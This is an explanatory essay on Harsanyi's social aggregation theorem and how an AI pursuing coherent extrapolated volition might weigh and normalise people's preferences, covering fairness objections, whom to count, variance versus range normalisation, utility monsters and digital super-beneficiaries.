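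The LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses this result to answer readers who dislike adding utilities because of utility monsters, imagined beings that gain so much from resources that maximizing the sum would give them everything. It argues that these readers should learn to accept sums, because under any other rule an AI meant to be friendly might do something bad for everyone. One commenter replied that anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion can say which premise they reject. Another asked how likely such a choice was and how much harm it would do, since adding utilities can also go wrong. Both replies are fair, and critics have objected to each of the theorem's premises.

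### Whether a group should satisfy the axioms

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that a group has reasons to care about fairness that the axioms exclude. Suppose Ana and Ben both need the only available heart, each scores 1 with it and 0 without it, and they have equal weights. Giving the heart to either of them totals 1, and tossing a coin for it totals 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the AI is indifferent between all three options. Diamond thought the toss was better than giving the heart to Ana outright, because it gives Ben a fair chance. But an agent that maximises expected utility can never rank a toss between two options above both of them, because the toss scores the average of the two. If Ana's weight were even slightly higher, at 1.01, giving her the heart would total 1.01 and the toss 1.005, so the AI would give her the heart every time.

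A defender of adding utilities can count fairness as part of the outcome. Losing a fair toss may be less bitter than being passed over. If that makes losing the toss worth 0.1 to the loser, the toss scores 1.1 and the AI prefers it. This works when people care how they are treated. If Ana and Ben care only about getting the heart, the toss adds nothing to either score, and Diamond would still want the toss.

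Another defence is that an AI that prefers to toss a coin would have to keep tossing it forever. Once the coin has come down for Ana, the AI still has one heart to give and two people who need it, so it should toss again. It can stop only if it takes into account that Ben has already had his chance. That seems sensible for an AI to remember, so I don't think this is much of an argument against Diamond.

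A reader of the LessWrong post gives a similar case with higher stakes. One agent scores 1 if 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another scores 1 if 90 per cent becomes staples. Without an AI they would fight, each with a 30 per cent chance of winning. If the AI gave either of them certain victory, the other's prospects would fall from 0.3 to 0. To leave neither worse off, the AI has to prefer an even lottery between the two outcomes, worth 0.5 to each agent, over either outcome for certain. The axioms forbid that preference. One option raised in the discussion is to let a coin decide which utility function to give the AI. The same reader points out that the AI would then not embody the two agents' joint preferences at all, because the coin would have settled their conflict.

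The axioms also cause trouble when people differ in patience. Pitis imagines an agent that adds up the value of work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, but each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Playing for ever is worth 1, working for ever is worth 3, and playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.2. The agent therefore plays today, planning to work from tomorrow. But each day it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing for ever, which is the worst of the three plans.

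An AI that served an impatient Ana and a patient Ben could have the same problem. Pitis shows that it can avoid this by keeping track of the past, which requires one extra parameter for each objective. But if the AI stuck to the original plan, Ana's impatience would soon leave her with almost no say, even if she and Ben began as equals. In the work and play example, ten days of discounting would cut the weight of play relative to work to about 1/350 of what it was at the start.

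### Whether unanimous preferences settle the matter

The two tosses with the fruit show what the unanimity condition assumes. In the first toss, Ana and Ben always do well or badly together, while in the second, one always does better than the other. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself would prefer the first. The theorem rules out that preference because neither Ana nor Ben prefers the first toss. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the condition. She also reports an objection that people may be the authority on their own tastes but not on the facts. Alignment writers usually answer this objection by having everyone's preferences depend on the AI's probabilities, which are presumably better than anyone else's.

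The LessWrong post replies to egalitarians that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, and that people's utility functions already account for this. If a second house is worth less to Ben than a first house is to Ana, the sum already favours giving the house to Ana. Adding a term for equality could lead the AI to do something everyone opposes. The reply is persuasive about houses and money, but an egalitarian can account for everyone's aversion to risk and still prefer the first toss, because they think a pattern across people can matter even if none of those people prefers it. The theorem's assumptions rule this out.

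For the same reason, an AI that satisfies Pareto indifference cannot give weight to anything that nobody cares about. If Ana, Ben and Cara were all indifferent to an ancient cave painting in the valley, the AI could not use the painting even to break a tie between two options. Harsanyi saw this as a virtue, because it prevents the supposed interests of a state or a culture from overriding the interests of the people in it.

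Some economists have looked for a less demanding kind of unanimity. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) describe a growing interest in welfare measures that take inequality into account. One such measure is the monetary value of a price change to the median consumer. Using it doesn't require comparing how intensely people want things, but they show that it violates Harsanyi's condition. They justify it instead with a condition on choices: if everyone agrees that society should choose one option more often than another, society must do so. Using the median would prevent one enormous claim from deciding the outcome, but an enormous loss to one person could also go uncounted. If a plan is worth 1 to Ana, 1 to Ben and −1,000 to Cara, the median is 1 and the plan goes ahead.

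### Whether preferences are the right input

Strong Pareto is a problem when some preferences are vicious. Pitis prefers the weaker condition, Pareto indifference, because of a case in which everyone is indifferent except a sociopath. Strong Pareto requires the AI to give the sociopath what he wants, while Pareto indifference lets it do the opposite by giving him a negative weight. However, that weight applies to all his preferences, so the AI would also oppose harmless ones, such as wanting dinner. To disregard only his cruelty, the AI would need a separate step before adding the utilities, like the one Armstrong suggests.

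Varying the weights by subject does not work either, because it can override a unanimous preference. A commenter on the LessWrong post devised an example in which Alice assigns a utility of 10 to a cure for prostate cancer and 15 to a cure for breast cancer, while Bob assigns 100 and 150. Since breast cancer mostly affects women and prostate cancer affects men, it might seem fair to double Alice's number for breast cancer and Bob's for prostate cancer. The prostate cancer cure then totals 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cancer cure 30 + 150 = 180. The AI would cure prostate cancer, although Alice and Bob both prefer a cure for breast cancer.

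Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the approach more broadly. They deny that rationality requires the axioms, so they would treat the theorem's first premise as optional. They add that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable, and that an aggregate of the preferences people express may not track value or welfare. Maximising that aggregate would also be computationally intractable, and people could gain by misreporting what they want. They think developers currently confuse all-things-considered preferences with judgements about a particular norm. For example, someone who marks one answer as more polite than another has not said which she would rather receive. They would have many AI systems follow norms that the people concerned agree on.

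Some of these objections apply mainly to AI systems that rely on what people report. An AI that could model minds in detail would be harder to fool, and idealisation is meant to deal with ill-informed preferences. The objection to the axioms is harder to avoid. If some of Cara's values remain incommensurable even on reflection, the theorem does not apply to her and gives the AI no reason to assign an exchange rate between those values.

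### What the utilities measure

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept, for the sake of argument, that the AI must add utilities, but deny that this makes it a utilitarian. A utilitarian adds up well-being, or how good people's lives are for them. The utilities in the theorem come from choices between lotteries and need not measure well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap by supposing that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities total about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has none, their utilities total about 3.2. A utilitarian would be indifferent, since well-being totals 10 either way, but the AI prefers the equal split. Its preference fits prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The same square root makes each person unwilling to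 stake 5 units on a double-or-nothing coin toss. The theorem therefore connects how much risk a person should accept in their own life with how much inequality society should accept between people.

The theorem leads to utilitarianism only if we assume that a prospect is better for someone exactly when its expected well-being is higher. That assumption implies that a fair coin toss that would either double everything good in your life or take it all away is just as good for you as keeping what you have, which is hard to believe.

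Harsanyi never took the objection seriously. He thought Sen was accepting a sum of utilities while refusing to call it utilitarian, and described this as a "camouflage operation". Greaves argues that Harsanyi was closer to the truth than his critics allow. In her view, words such as "well-being" did not refer to any one numerical scale before decision theory existed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to saying that one box is twice the size of another, which might refer to the length of its sides, the area of its faces or its volume. If Greaves is right, Harsanyi was free to choose the scale that made utilitarianism true.

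The AI would make the same decisions whichever side is right, but the dispute affects how it could defend them. Suppose Ben loses his home because Ana's utility for the dam is higher than his for the park. If Sen is right, the difference might reflect only how each of them feels about gambling. If Greaves is right, there may be no further fact about who gains more, and Ben could reasonably object that someone chose the scale used to compare their utilities.

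### Who is counted

The theorem holds for any fixed list of individuals. Anyone left off the list counts only to the extent that those on it care about them. Suppose a plan for the valley is worth 1 each to Ana, Ben and Cara but makes a hundred hens miserable, lowering each hen's score by 5. Ana hates this, which takes 2 off her score. If the list contains only the three people, the plan totals 1 and the AI carries it out. If it also contains the hens, each with a hundredth of a person's weight, they take off another 5 and the plan totals −4. But enough hens could also outweigh the people. With a million hens on the list at the same weight, a benefit of 0.01 to each would add 100 to the total, while the three people could never total more than 30 on their original scales.

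CEV counts everyone now alive. On Arbital, Yudkowsky defends this partly as a way to avoid a fight over who controls the future. People can agree on this simple rule without much negotiation, and it includes everyone who could support the project or resent being left out. It also includes infants and tribes that have never heard of AI. They have no power over the project, but Yudkowsky thinks ignoring them would be the act of a jerk, and they will have to live in the resulting future. He leaves out the dead, though the AI could still consider them if a large majority of the living would want that on reflection.

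Yudkowsky gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. We might be wrong about how much they matter, and including them would make that mistake permanent, whereas reflection could correct the mistake of leaving them out. Their extrapolated wishes might also be alarming. Finally, people who care about animals can use some of their own influence to protect them, which is fairer to those who don't. He recognises that the first two reasons would equally allow the project's contributors to extrapolate only themselves, since they might be wrong to include everyone else, and other people's wishes might be horrifying. The cases differ because the rest of humanity, unlike animals, can object to being excluded.

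This version of his scheme gives contributors a limited check, in case most people would allow cruelty to artificial people even on reflection. Contributors could then, through their extrapolated wishes, reject the whole result but not edit it. If they did, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power.

A reader replied that avoiding conflict is a poor argument for equal weights. Equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to cause trouble. Someone concerned only with peace would give the powerful enough influence to keep them from defecting. I think this is right, and that Yudkowsky's case for equal weights has to rest mostly on his point about not being a jerk. But I find it hard to see why that point should protect infants and not animals.

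Moret presses this argument in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, which proposes extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings, including any digital minds that people create. He compares ordinary CEV to a version that counts only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Men might look after women's interests on reflection, but nobody would think it safe to rely on this. Relying on humans to look after animals seems riskier still, because people already inflict great suffering on farm animals for the small benefit of how they taste. If animals were included, their own desire not to suffer would count directly. Moret also thinks Yudkowsky draws the wrong conclusion from uncertainty, and would include a being if there is a non-negligible chance that it can suffer.

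Future beings are harder to include. If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could score highly by creating vast numbers of digital minds that are easy to please. Moret would have it count only those who exist at the time, and add others as they come into existence. Those already counted would decide which minds to create, and he expects them to foresee this danger. The LessWrong post instead assumes a fixed population, because a changing one gives people a reason to create, destroy or modify others to shift the total. Moret's rule doesn't remove that incentive, since a faction could still gain by creating minds that agree with it, and everyone else would have to stop that faction.

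Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to implement his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds but misjudged what makes them suffer might create enormous numbers of miserable ones, and an attempt to include animals could provoke a backlash that leaves the animals worse off.

### The weights

Once the list is settled, the theorem implies that each individual on it has a weight but doesn't determine its size. Harsanyi thought that anyone who satisfied the premises would be acting as if they had compared people's utilities, just as someone who bets consistently acts as if they had assigned probabilities. But the same behavior is consistent with many different comparisons. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the weights become equal if we add a principle of impartiality, that swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse, but we can apply this principle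 only if we already know when Ana and Ben are equally well off.

Sometimes we can't work out the AI's weights even from its choices. The proof with the fruit depended on changing what Ana gets without changing what Ben gets. That isn't possible in the valley, where all three people have to live with the same plan. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that more than one set of weights can then fit the same choices. The table compares an AI that weighs everyone equally with one that gives Ana a weight of about 3.93, Ben about 3.53 and Cara 0. The canal is a new plan that would ruin Cara. It is worth 10 to Ana, 8 to Ben and −20 to Cara.

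| | Dam | Farms | Park | Canal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14 | **23** | 10 | −2 |
| No weight for Cara | 39 | 48 | 35 | **68** |

The second AI's totals for the first three plans are all higher by the same amount, about 25. The two AIs would therefore make the same choice between any of those plans, or any lotteries over them, and nobody could tell from those choices which one ignored Cara. The difference would appear only when one of them found the canal and built it.

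## Putting different people's preferences on one scale

People's choices cannot show which weights the AI should use. Suppose there are only two possible outcomes. In the first, Ana gets an ice cream and a stranger stabs Ben. In the second, neither happens. Ana and Ben each care only about what happens to themselves, so Ana prefers the first outcome and Ben prefers the second. Now suppose they have to share a dessert, and Ana prefers chocolate while Ben prefers vanilla. In both cases, Ana prefers one outcome and Ben prefers the other. Offering them lotteries would reveal nothing more, because each would simply choose the highest chance of the outcome they prefer. An AI that knew only these preferences would have to treat the two cases the same way.

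Observing more of their choices would help a little. Ben would give up his savings to avoid the knife, and Ana wouldn't give up a day's pay for the ice cream. But this shows that Ben has more at stake only if we assume that money matters about as much to him as to her. Suppose two people always make the same choices, although one feels everything much more intensely than the other. Both would climb three flights of stairs for vanilla, because the calmer one cares less about the ice cream but also minds the stairs less. Economists have the same difficulty when they estimate utilities from what people buy. As Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey note, they cannot identify average utility from the data without some assumption about how to compare consumers.

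### Setting the scale by a statistic

One solution is to set each person's scale from the shape of their utility function. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study rules that measure how spread out someone's utilities are and then rescale them so that everyone has the same spread. Suppose there are N options, and u(x) is a person's utility for option x, with mean μ and median m. Each rule divides the person's utilities by a number s:

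- Range normalisation: s = max u − min u
- Variance normalisation: s = √[(1/N) Σ (u(x) − μ)²], the standard deviation
- Mean absolute deviation: s = (1/N) Σ |u(x) − m|
- Mean difference: s = (1/N²) Σ Σ |u(x) − u(y)|, taken over all pairs of options

Range normalisation sets the gap between each person's best and worst options to 1. The valley's original numbers use this convention. In the valley, the farms win under all four rules. The standard deviations for Ana, Ben and Cara are 4.11, 4.19 and 4.11, and with three options the other three measures are exactly proportional to one another. The rules' results can differ much more when there are many options.

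### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mainly discuss someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct. She wants to consider both how likely each theory is and how much is at stake according to it, but moral theories have no common unit either. The authors propose a principle of equal say, under which theories she finds equally credible should have equal influence on what she does. They expect their arguments to apply to comparisons between people as well.

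They reject range normalisation because of cases like this one. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Equalising the ranges makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Under range normalisation, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001 per cent. The absolutist theory has so much influence because it puts almost every option at the top or bottom of its scale.

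Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli had each suggested another measure, to show that choosing the range was arbitrary. Sen's amounts to the distance from the worst option to the mean, and Sepielli's is the distance from the mean to the best. Both are flawed because they treat mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose one person likes 99 of 100 options equally and dreads the last, while another is indifferent between 99 and longs for the last. If the exceptional option differs from the rest by one unit in each case, the distance from mean to best is 0.01 for the fearful person and 0.99 for the hopeful one. Sepielli's measure would therefore give the fearful person 99 times as much weight.

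The paper gives two arguments for variance. One starts from the fact that somebody who rates every option equally has no influence on a sum. With N options, a utility function is a point in N-dimensional space, and the functions that rate everything equally form a straight line. The distance from Ana's point to that line is √Σ(u(x) − μ)², which is proportional to her standard deviation. If influence is distance from the line, giving everyone equal influence means giving everyone equal variance. The result depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the differences along each axis, we equalize mean absolute deviation instead, and if we count only the largest difference, we equalize the range. The paper acknowledges that ordinary distance isn't obviously the right choice, but notes that it treats all directions alike.

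Their other argument is based on voting power. Suppose we don't yet know anyone else's preferences, and we give Ana's a tiny amount of extra weight. This might tip the decision from option y to option x, which she likes better. The chance of tipping it is proportional to the gap between u(x) and u(y), because a bigger gap changes the total more. If the decision tips, Ana gains that same gap, so her expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice her variance, so equal variances give everyone the same expected gain from a little extra weight. If we equalized only people's chances of tipping the decision, ignoring how much they gained, we would equalize mean difference instead of variance.

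Variance is the only measure that both arguments support, and the authors tentatively conclude that it is the best statistical method. They do not claim that statistical methods are better than other ways of comparing people's preferences. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with the same three philosophers, is more pessimistic and says that the search for a principled method failed in a certain sense.

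### Which options to count

All these rules need a list of options, and changing the list can change the outcome. If the AI rescales everyone's utilities for each decision, the ice cream and the stabbing count equally, because when there are only two options, every rule makes the gap between them the same size for everyone. The AI then chooses between two options by majority vote, which can produce a cycle. Suppose that, from best to worst, four people out of ten rank three plans C, B, A, three rank them A, C, B, and three rank them B, A, C. The AI would choose B over A by seven to three, C over B by seven to three, and A over C by six to four.

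Adding options can also change the ranking of those already on the list. With the three original plans, range normalisation puts the dam ahead of the park by 1.4 to 1. The AI then adds the larger park, which scores 12 for Ben and −8 for each of the two women. The range grows to 18 for Ana and for Cara but only to 12 for Ben, and the original park overtakes the dam by 1.72 to 1.67. Nobody has changed their mind about either plan, but Ana and Cara have lost influence because the AI added an option that would hurt them.

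Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would therefore rescale once, over all the options a person might ever face, and weight the options by how likely she would have thought them before seeing any evidence. This avoids the circles and lets a decision matter more to one person than to another. They accept that people could rarely do this calculation, because they aim to say which choice is right, not to offer a usable procedure. A very capable AI might manage it, but its builders would still have to supply the probabilities, and their choice of probabilities would indirectly determine how much each person counts.

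### A wish for exactly one outcome

Variance normalisation can let one person with an unusual utility function outvote billions. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg's January 2025 LessWrong post, gives the example of Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and thinks all the others are equally bad. Bob would get that outcome even if everyone else thought it the worst possible.

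Cederborg gives no figures, but they are easy to calculate. Suppose Bob rates one of N options at 1 and the rest at 0, and all options count equally. His mean is 1/N and his standard deviation is √(N − 1)/N, so after rescaling, the gap between his favourite and everything else is N/√(N − 1), or about √N. Someone who rates half the options at 1 and half at 0 has a standard deviation of 1/2, so her gap is 2. Bob can therefore outvote about √N/2 people like her. To outvote 8 billion of them, he needs √N to be more than 16 billion, which takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. The table gives the same calculation for the other rules.

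| | Bob's gap | Gap for a half-and-half person | People Bob can outvote | Options he needs to outvote 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | None | No number is enough |
| Variance | about √N | 2 | about √N/2 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Mean absolute deviation | N | 2 | N/2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Mean difference | about N/2 | 2 | about N/4 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |

An AI that can rearrange the world could easily have this many options, since 68 independent yes-or-no decisions produce more than 2.6 × 10²⁰ combinations. The result also changes little if the other people's preferences are less simple. If their utilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have a gap of about 3.5 and Bob would need about 7.7 × 10²⁰ options, only about three times as many.

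Cederborg argues that people with normal preferences are not especially fussy, because they have many nearly best options and many nearly worst ones. If Steve's ideal is a world full of people leading pleasant lives, countless small changes to those people and their circumstances would leave it nearly ideal. Bob, however, might care only about having the AI build one exact successor as soon as possible and hand it complete control. Almost any change would then ruin the outcome for him.

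Cederborg suggests that the same difficulty hardly arises for someone choosing between moral theories, because such a person considers only a few actions. She is also unlikely to believe in a theory that ranks outcomes higher for being bad by the standards of her other theories, whereas among billions of people some will certainly want to hurt others.

Bob can outvote everyone else even if the options don't count equally, provided his favourite outcome is improbable enough. If that outcome has probability p instead of 1/N, his gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)), or about 1/√p when p is small. Unequal probabilities therefore help the rest of humanity only if they make his outcome more likely. At one in a million, his gap is about 1,000 and he can outvote 500 people. He can outvote 8 billion only if the probability is below about 4 × 10⁻²¹, but a precisely specified future could easily be that improbable.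 A group could also take control with a less improbable outcome. If 16 million people, about 0.2 per cent of humanity, wanted the same one-in-a-million outcome and nothing else, they could match everyone else combined.

The builders might try to stop Bob by sorting all futures into 10,000 kinds of similar futures and counting each kind once. Bob then has only a very slight preference for the kind that contains his favourite, since nearly every future in it is as bad to him as the rest. However, variance normalisation magnifies that preference until his variance matches everyone else's. This creates a gap of about 100 between that kind and the others, which lets him outvote 50 people. Grouping is far safer, but it ignores all differences between futures of the same kind, including differences that ordinary people care about, and the builders would have to decide which of those to ignore.

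### A worst outcome that shrinks everything else

Under range normalisation, Bob has no more influence than anyone else, because nobody's gap can exceed 1. But one extreme outcome can make the rest of a person's preferences count for almost nothing. Suppose Cara thinks that decades of torture would be a million times worse than losing her home. If that is her whole range, losing her home counts for a millionth of a unit. Ben cannot imagine anything more than ten times worse than losing his view of the park, so his view counts for a tenth of a unit. The AI would take the homes of nearly 100,000 people like Cara to preserve Ben's view.

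Including torture on the list of options shrinks the weight of Cara's everyday interests, even if she is in no danger of it. If everyone's worst outcome were equally far from ordinary life, all their everyday interests would shrink equally and the effect would cancel out. The rule disadvantages Cara because her worst outcome is much further from ordinary life than Ben's.

Variance normalisation reduces the problem if torture is rare enough among the options. Suppose Cara keeps her home in half of them, loses it in almost all the others, and faces torture in one in a million. The standard deviation of her utilities is then about 1,000, so keeping her home counts for 0.001 units, compared with 2 if torture were not an option. Mean absolute deviation works much better, since keeping her home then counts for about 0.67 units. But avoiding torture counts for about 670,000 units on that scale,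 enough to outvote some 330,000 people who each prefer the opposite by 2 units.

Perhaps avoiding torture should outweigh a great many small benefits. But Bob's favourite outcome is also a rare option far from all the others, and a formula based only on the spread of the numbers treats his obsession and Cara's dread alike. To give Cara's home its proper weight, the formula has to limit how much rare extremes affect her scale. Those extremes then become huge on that scale, as Bob's favourite outcome does on his.

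### Looking for a common unit elsewhere

Another approach is to measure preferences by how strongly people feel about them. This gives the right answer about the ice cream and the stabbing, and an AI that could study brains might detect the difference between the calm person and the intense one. But the AI would still need a theory of how much feeling a given brain state involves, and it could not test that theory by observing the two people's choices. This approach would also give less influence to people who had learned to bear misfortune calmly. And some preferences involve little feeling, such as a wish for the valley to remain wild after one's death.

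The builders could instead choose a reference outcome and give it the same value for everyone. If losing one's home counted as −1 for each person, losing Cara's home would count as much as losing Ben's. But if a traveller cared about losing her home only a hundredth as much as most people do, relative to her other concerns, setting that loss at −1 would multiply the weight of all her other preferences by a hundred. A fixed reference also puts no upper limit on anyone's claims, so it doesn't protect against a utility monster.

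Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that the choice of reference can determine which of two moral theories prevails when they disagree about population. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's well-being, while average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people. If we assume that the stakes are equal under both theories in worlds with one person, total utilitarianism outweighs average utilitarianism in almost every real decision involving population, because the real world contains billions of people. Average utilitarianism almost always prevails if we instead assume equal stakes in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

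Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, try to derive equal weights from general conditions. They start from Harsanyi's framework and add anonymity, which means that swapping people's preferences must not change the ranking of options. They then ask what other information the AI may use, with an example of five kindergarten children. Under plan x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under plan y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the AI considers only these two plans, x wins by four votes to one. If it also considers conceivable outcomes in which each of the other four dies, y wins, because an extra toy is then a tiny gain on their scales, while the fifth child's death is still a loss of nearly the full scale.

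Their central condition is that adding or removing an outcome should not affect how the AI ranks the rest if each person finds that outcome exactly as good as some lottery over the others. This means that only a person's best and worst outcomes can affect the scale. Together with the other conditions, it implies that the AI should scale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and add them with equal weight. In one version of the result, 0 and 1 are each person's worst and best available options, so new options can change the ranking of old ones, as the larger park did. In the other, they are the worst and best conceivable outcomes, so the ranking stays the same whatever is available.

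Both versions are forms of range normalisation, and the condition rules out variance normalisation because adding middling outcomes changes a person's variance. The dispute with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore depends largely on whether the number of middling outcomes should matter. Bob's case is a good reason to say it shouldn't, but Sophie's is a good reason to say it should.

Peitler and Schlag's axioms would not have protected Cara, and they might not protect the sick child either. Suppose only that child can conceive of something a million times worse than dying. Dying then lowers the child's utility by about a millionth of a unit. If an extra toy raises the utility of each of the other four by a thousandth of a unit, the AI lets the child die so that each of them can have one.

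These comparisons may not need to be accurate. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) shows that in a large population with certain statistical regularities, very noisy comparisons between people are often good enough to estimate the utilitarian total. Ordinary mistakes can cancel out if the AI overestimates some people's stakes and underestimates others'. But random errors about other people are unlikely to cancel Bob's multiplier of 16 billion.

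### Whom each method favours

Every way of setting the scale gives some kinds of people more influence than others.

| | More influence for people who | Less influence for people who |
|---|---|---|
| Range | rate most options near one extreme or the other | have one outcome far better or worse than the rest |
| Variance | care about a rare outcome and little else | divide the options into two large groups, good and bad |
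| Mean absolute deviation or mean difference | care about a rare outcome and little else, even more than under variance | divide the options into two large groups, good and bad |
| Felt intensity | react strongly to everything | are calm, or care about things that stir little feeling |
| Fixed reference outcome | care little about the reference | care more about the reference than about most things |
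| Equal weights from Peitler and Schlag's axioms | do well under range normalisation | do badly under range normalisation |

For an AI that nobody could overrule, range normalisation has the advantage that no one can contribute more than one unit to any decision, so a single fanatic could not outweigh billions of people with ordinary stakes in it. The drawback is that people like Cara may count for almost nothing in everyday matters.

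One compromise would be to use variance but limit everyone's range to 10 units. Bob could then outvote only five half-and-half people. But the limit would also reduce the weight of Cara's home from 0.001 to 0.00001, because her dread of torture affects the formula in the same way as Bob's obsession.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is vulnerable to lying, unless it makes one person a dictator. If the AI used range normalisation and relied on what people told it, Cara could make her home count a million times as much by pretending that losing it was the worst thing that could happen to her.

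## Very large claims: utility monsters, unlimited stakes and copied minds

Even if the builders find the right common scale and nobody lies to the AI, one claim could override all the others because it really is that large. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick used this possibility to attack utilitarianism. He imagined utility monsters, beings who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose, and wrote that the theory seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

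For example, suppose nine people and a monster have 1,000 loaves to share. A person gets √x units of utility from x loaves, and the monster gets 100√x. Total utility is highest when the next crumb would add the same utility whoever ate it, which happens when the monster has 10,000 times as much bread as each person. The AI therefore gives the monster about 999 loaves and each person about a tenth of a loaf. It would divide the bread the same way even if an illness took a million units off the monster's utility however much it ate, leaving it far less happy than the others, because the division depends only on how much utility each extra loaf adds.

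### Whether the monster's claim should win

Derek Parfit replied that nobody can really imagine such a being, because its life would have to be millions of times as worth living as the life of the luckiest person we know. In a passage that Barabo quotes, Parfit compares this gap to the one between our lives at their best and those of barely conscious creatures.

In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell suggests that happiness may have an upper limit. He thinks it would be irrational to give up fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred good years or immediate death. If so, a hundred good years are not worth twice as much as fifty, perhaps because people can complete their most important projects in a normal lifetime. Readers who try to imagine Nozick's utility monster may therefore picture a creature only somewhat happier than they are. They may rightly conclude that feeding everyone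 to it would be terrible, and adding up utilities would lead to the same conclusion.

Barabo also quotes Daniel Hausman, who argued in 1995 that the utility monster is impossible if utilities only rank outcomes, and that cardinal utilities don't make it possible either. This is true of utility functions on their own, but once the builders have chosen a common unit, one person's gains could be enormous.

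It is also harder to justify limiting how much suffering counts than how much happiness counts. Chappell imagines an unkillable being in constant agony and a pile of resources that nobody owns. The resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. He thinks the being should get everything, and I find this hard to deny. He then supposes that the resources belong to people who would die without them, and that no future generations depend on those people. He finds the case for sacrificing them much less obvious but still defensible, on the grounds that death is not as bad as centuries of torture and that the being suffers only because other people happened to start with what it needs.

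An AI that maximised total utility would treat both cases alike. It would consider ownership only for its effects on somebody's utility, so it would take resources from their owners as readily as it would hand out unowned ones.

Chappell concludes that one being's interests can rightly outweigh everyone else's. In his view, Nozick's utility monster may trouble us because it is already doing well, and we think benefits matter more when they go to those who are badly off. Someone who thinks it wrong to take from some people to help others will still object, but they should object just as much when the beneficiaries are a million ordinary people. The example therefore supports giving priority to the worse off more than it supports ignoring large claims.

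### Digital minds that benefit more than people

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that people may one day create such beings. They assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious, and they use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. (They call a being whose interests matter more because of its higher moral status a super-patient, and acknowledge that this idea is more controversial.)

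Digital minds might need far fewer resources than people do. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Computer clocks also run millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times as fast as people, and fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

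Their pleasures could be more intense too. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce, while a single meal or act of mating improves those chances far less. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. Engineers designing a mind would not have to reproduce this imbalance.

A superhumanly strong preference is harder to define, because preferences have no common unit. Shulman and Bostrom point out that normalisations that give everyone an equal say mostly stop anyone from dominating through strength of preference. But such methods could give a thermostat as much weight as a person, and they leave out the feelings we normally use to judge how badly someone wants something. They would also stop Chappell's tortured being from dominating, because its wish for relief would get no more weight than a comfortable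 person's strongest wish.

According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which collects expert forecasts, even a few super-beneficiaries could account for the vast majority of all welfare, so their share is likely to be either almost nothing or almost everything.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. Judged by total welfare, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. But an AI that maximised total welfare would give super-beneficiaries the last 0.01 per cent too, leaving humans with nothing, because that would make the total slightly higher.

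We could avoid the conflict by not creating super-beneficiaries, much as Nicholas Agar argues against creating "posthumans". One defence of this is that we have duties only to people who already exist, but then we would have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Rejecting utilitarianism would not remove the conflict, because on many other moral views a being that benefits more has a stronger claim to public aid and scarce resources.

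### Claims with no limit

A super-beneficiary's claim is finite, but a religious believer might value salvation infinitely. His preferences would then violate the continuity axiom. He would prefer any chance of salvation, however small, to a good lunch, so no lottery between salvation and going hungry would be equal in value to the lunch for him. The builders must either replace his preferences with finite ones or include infinite values in the aggregate objective.

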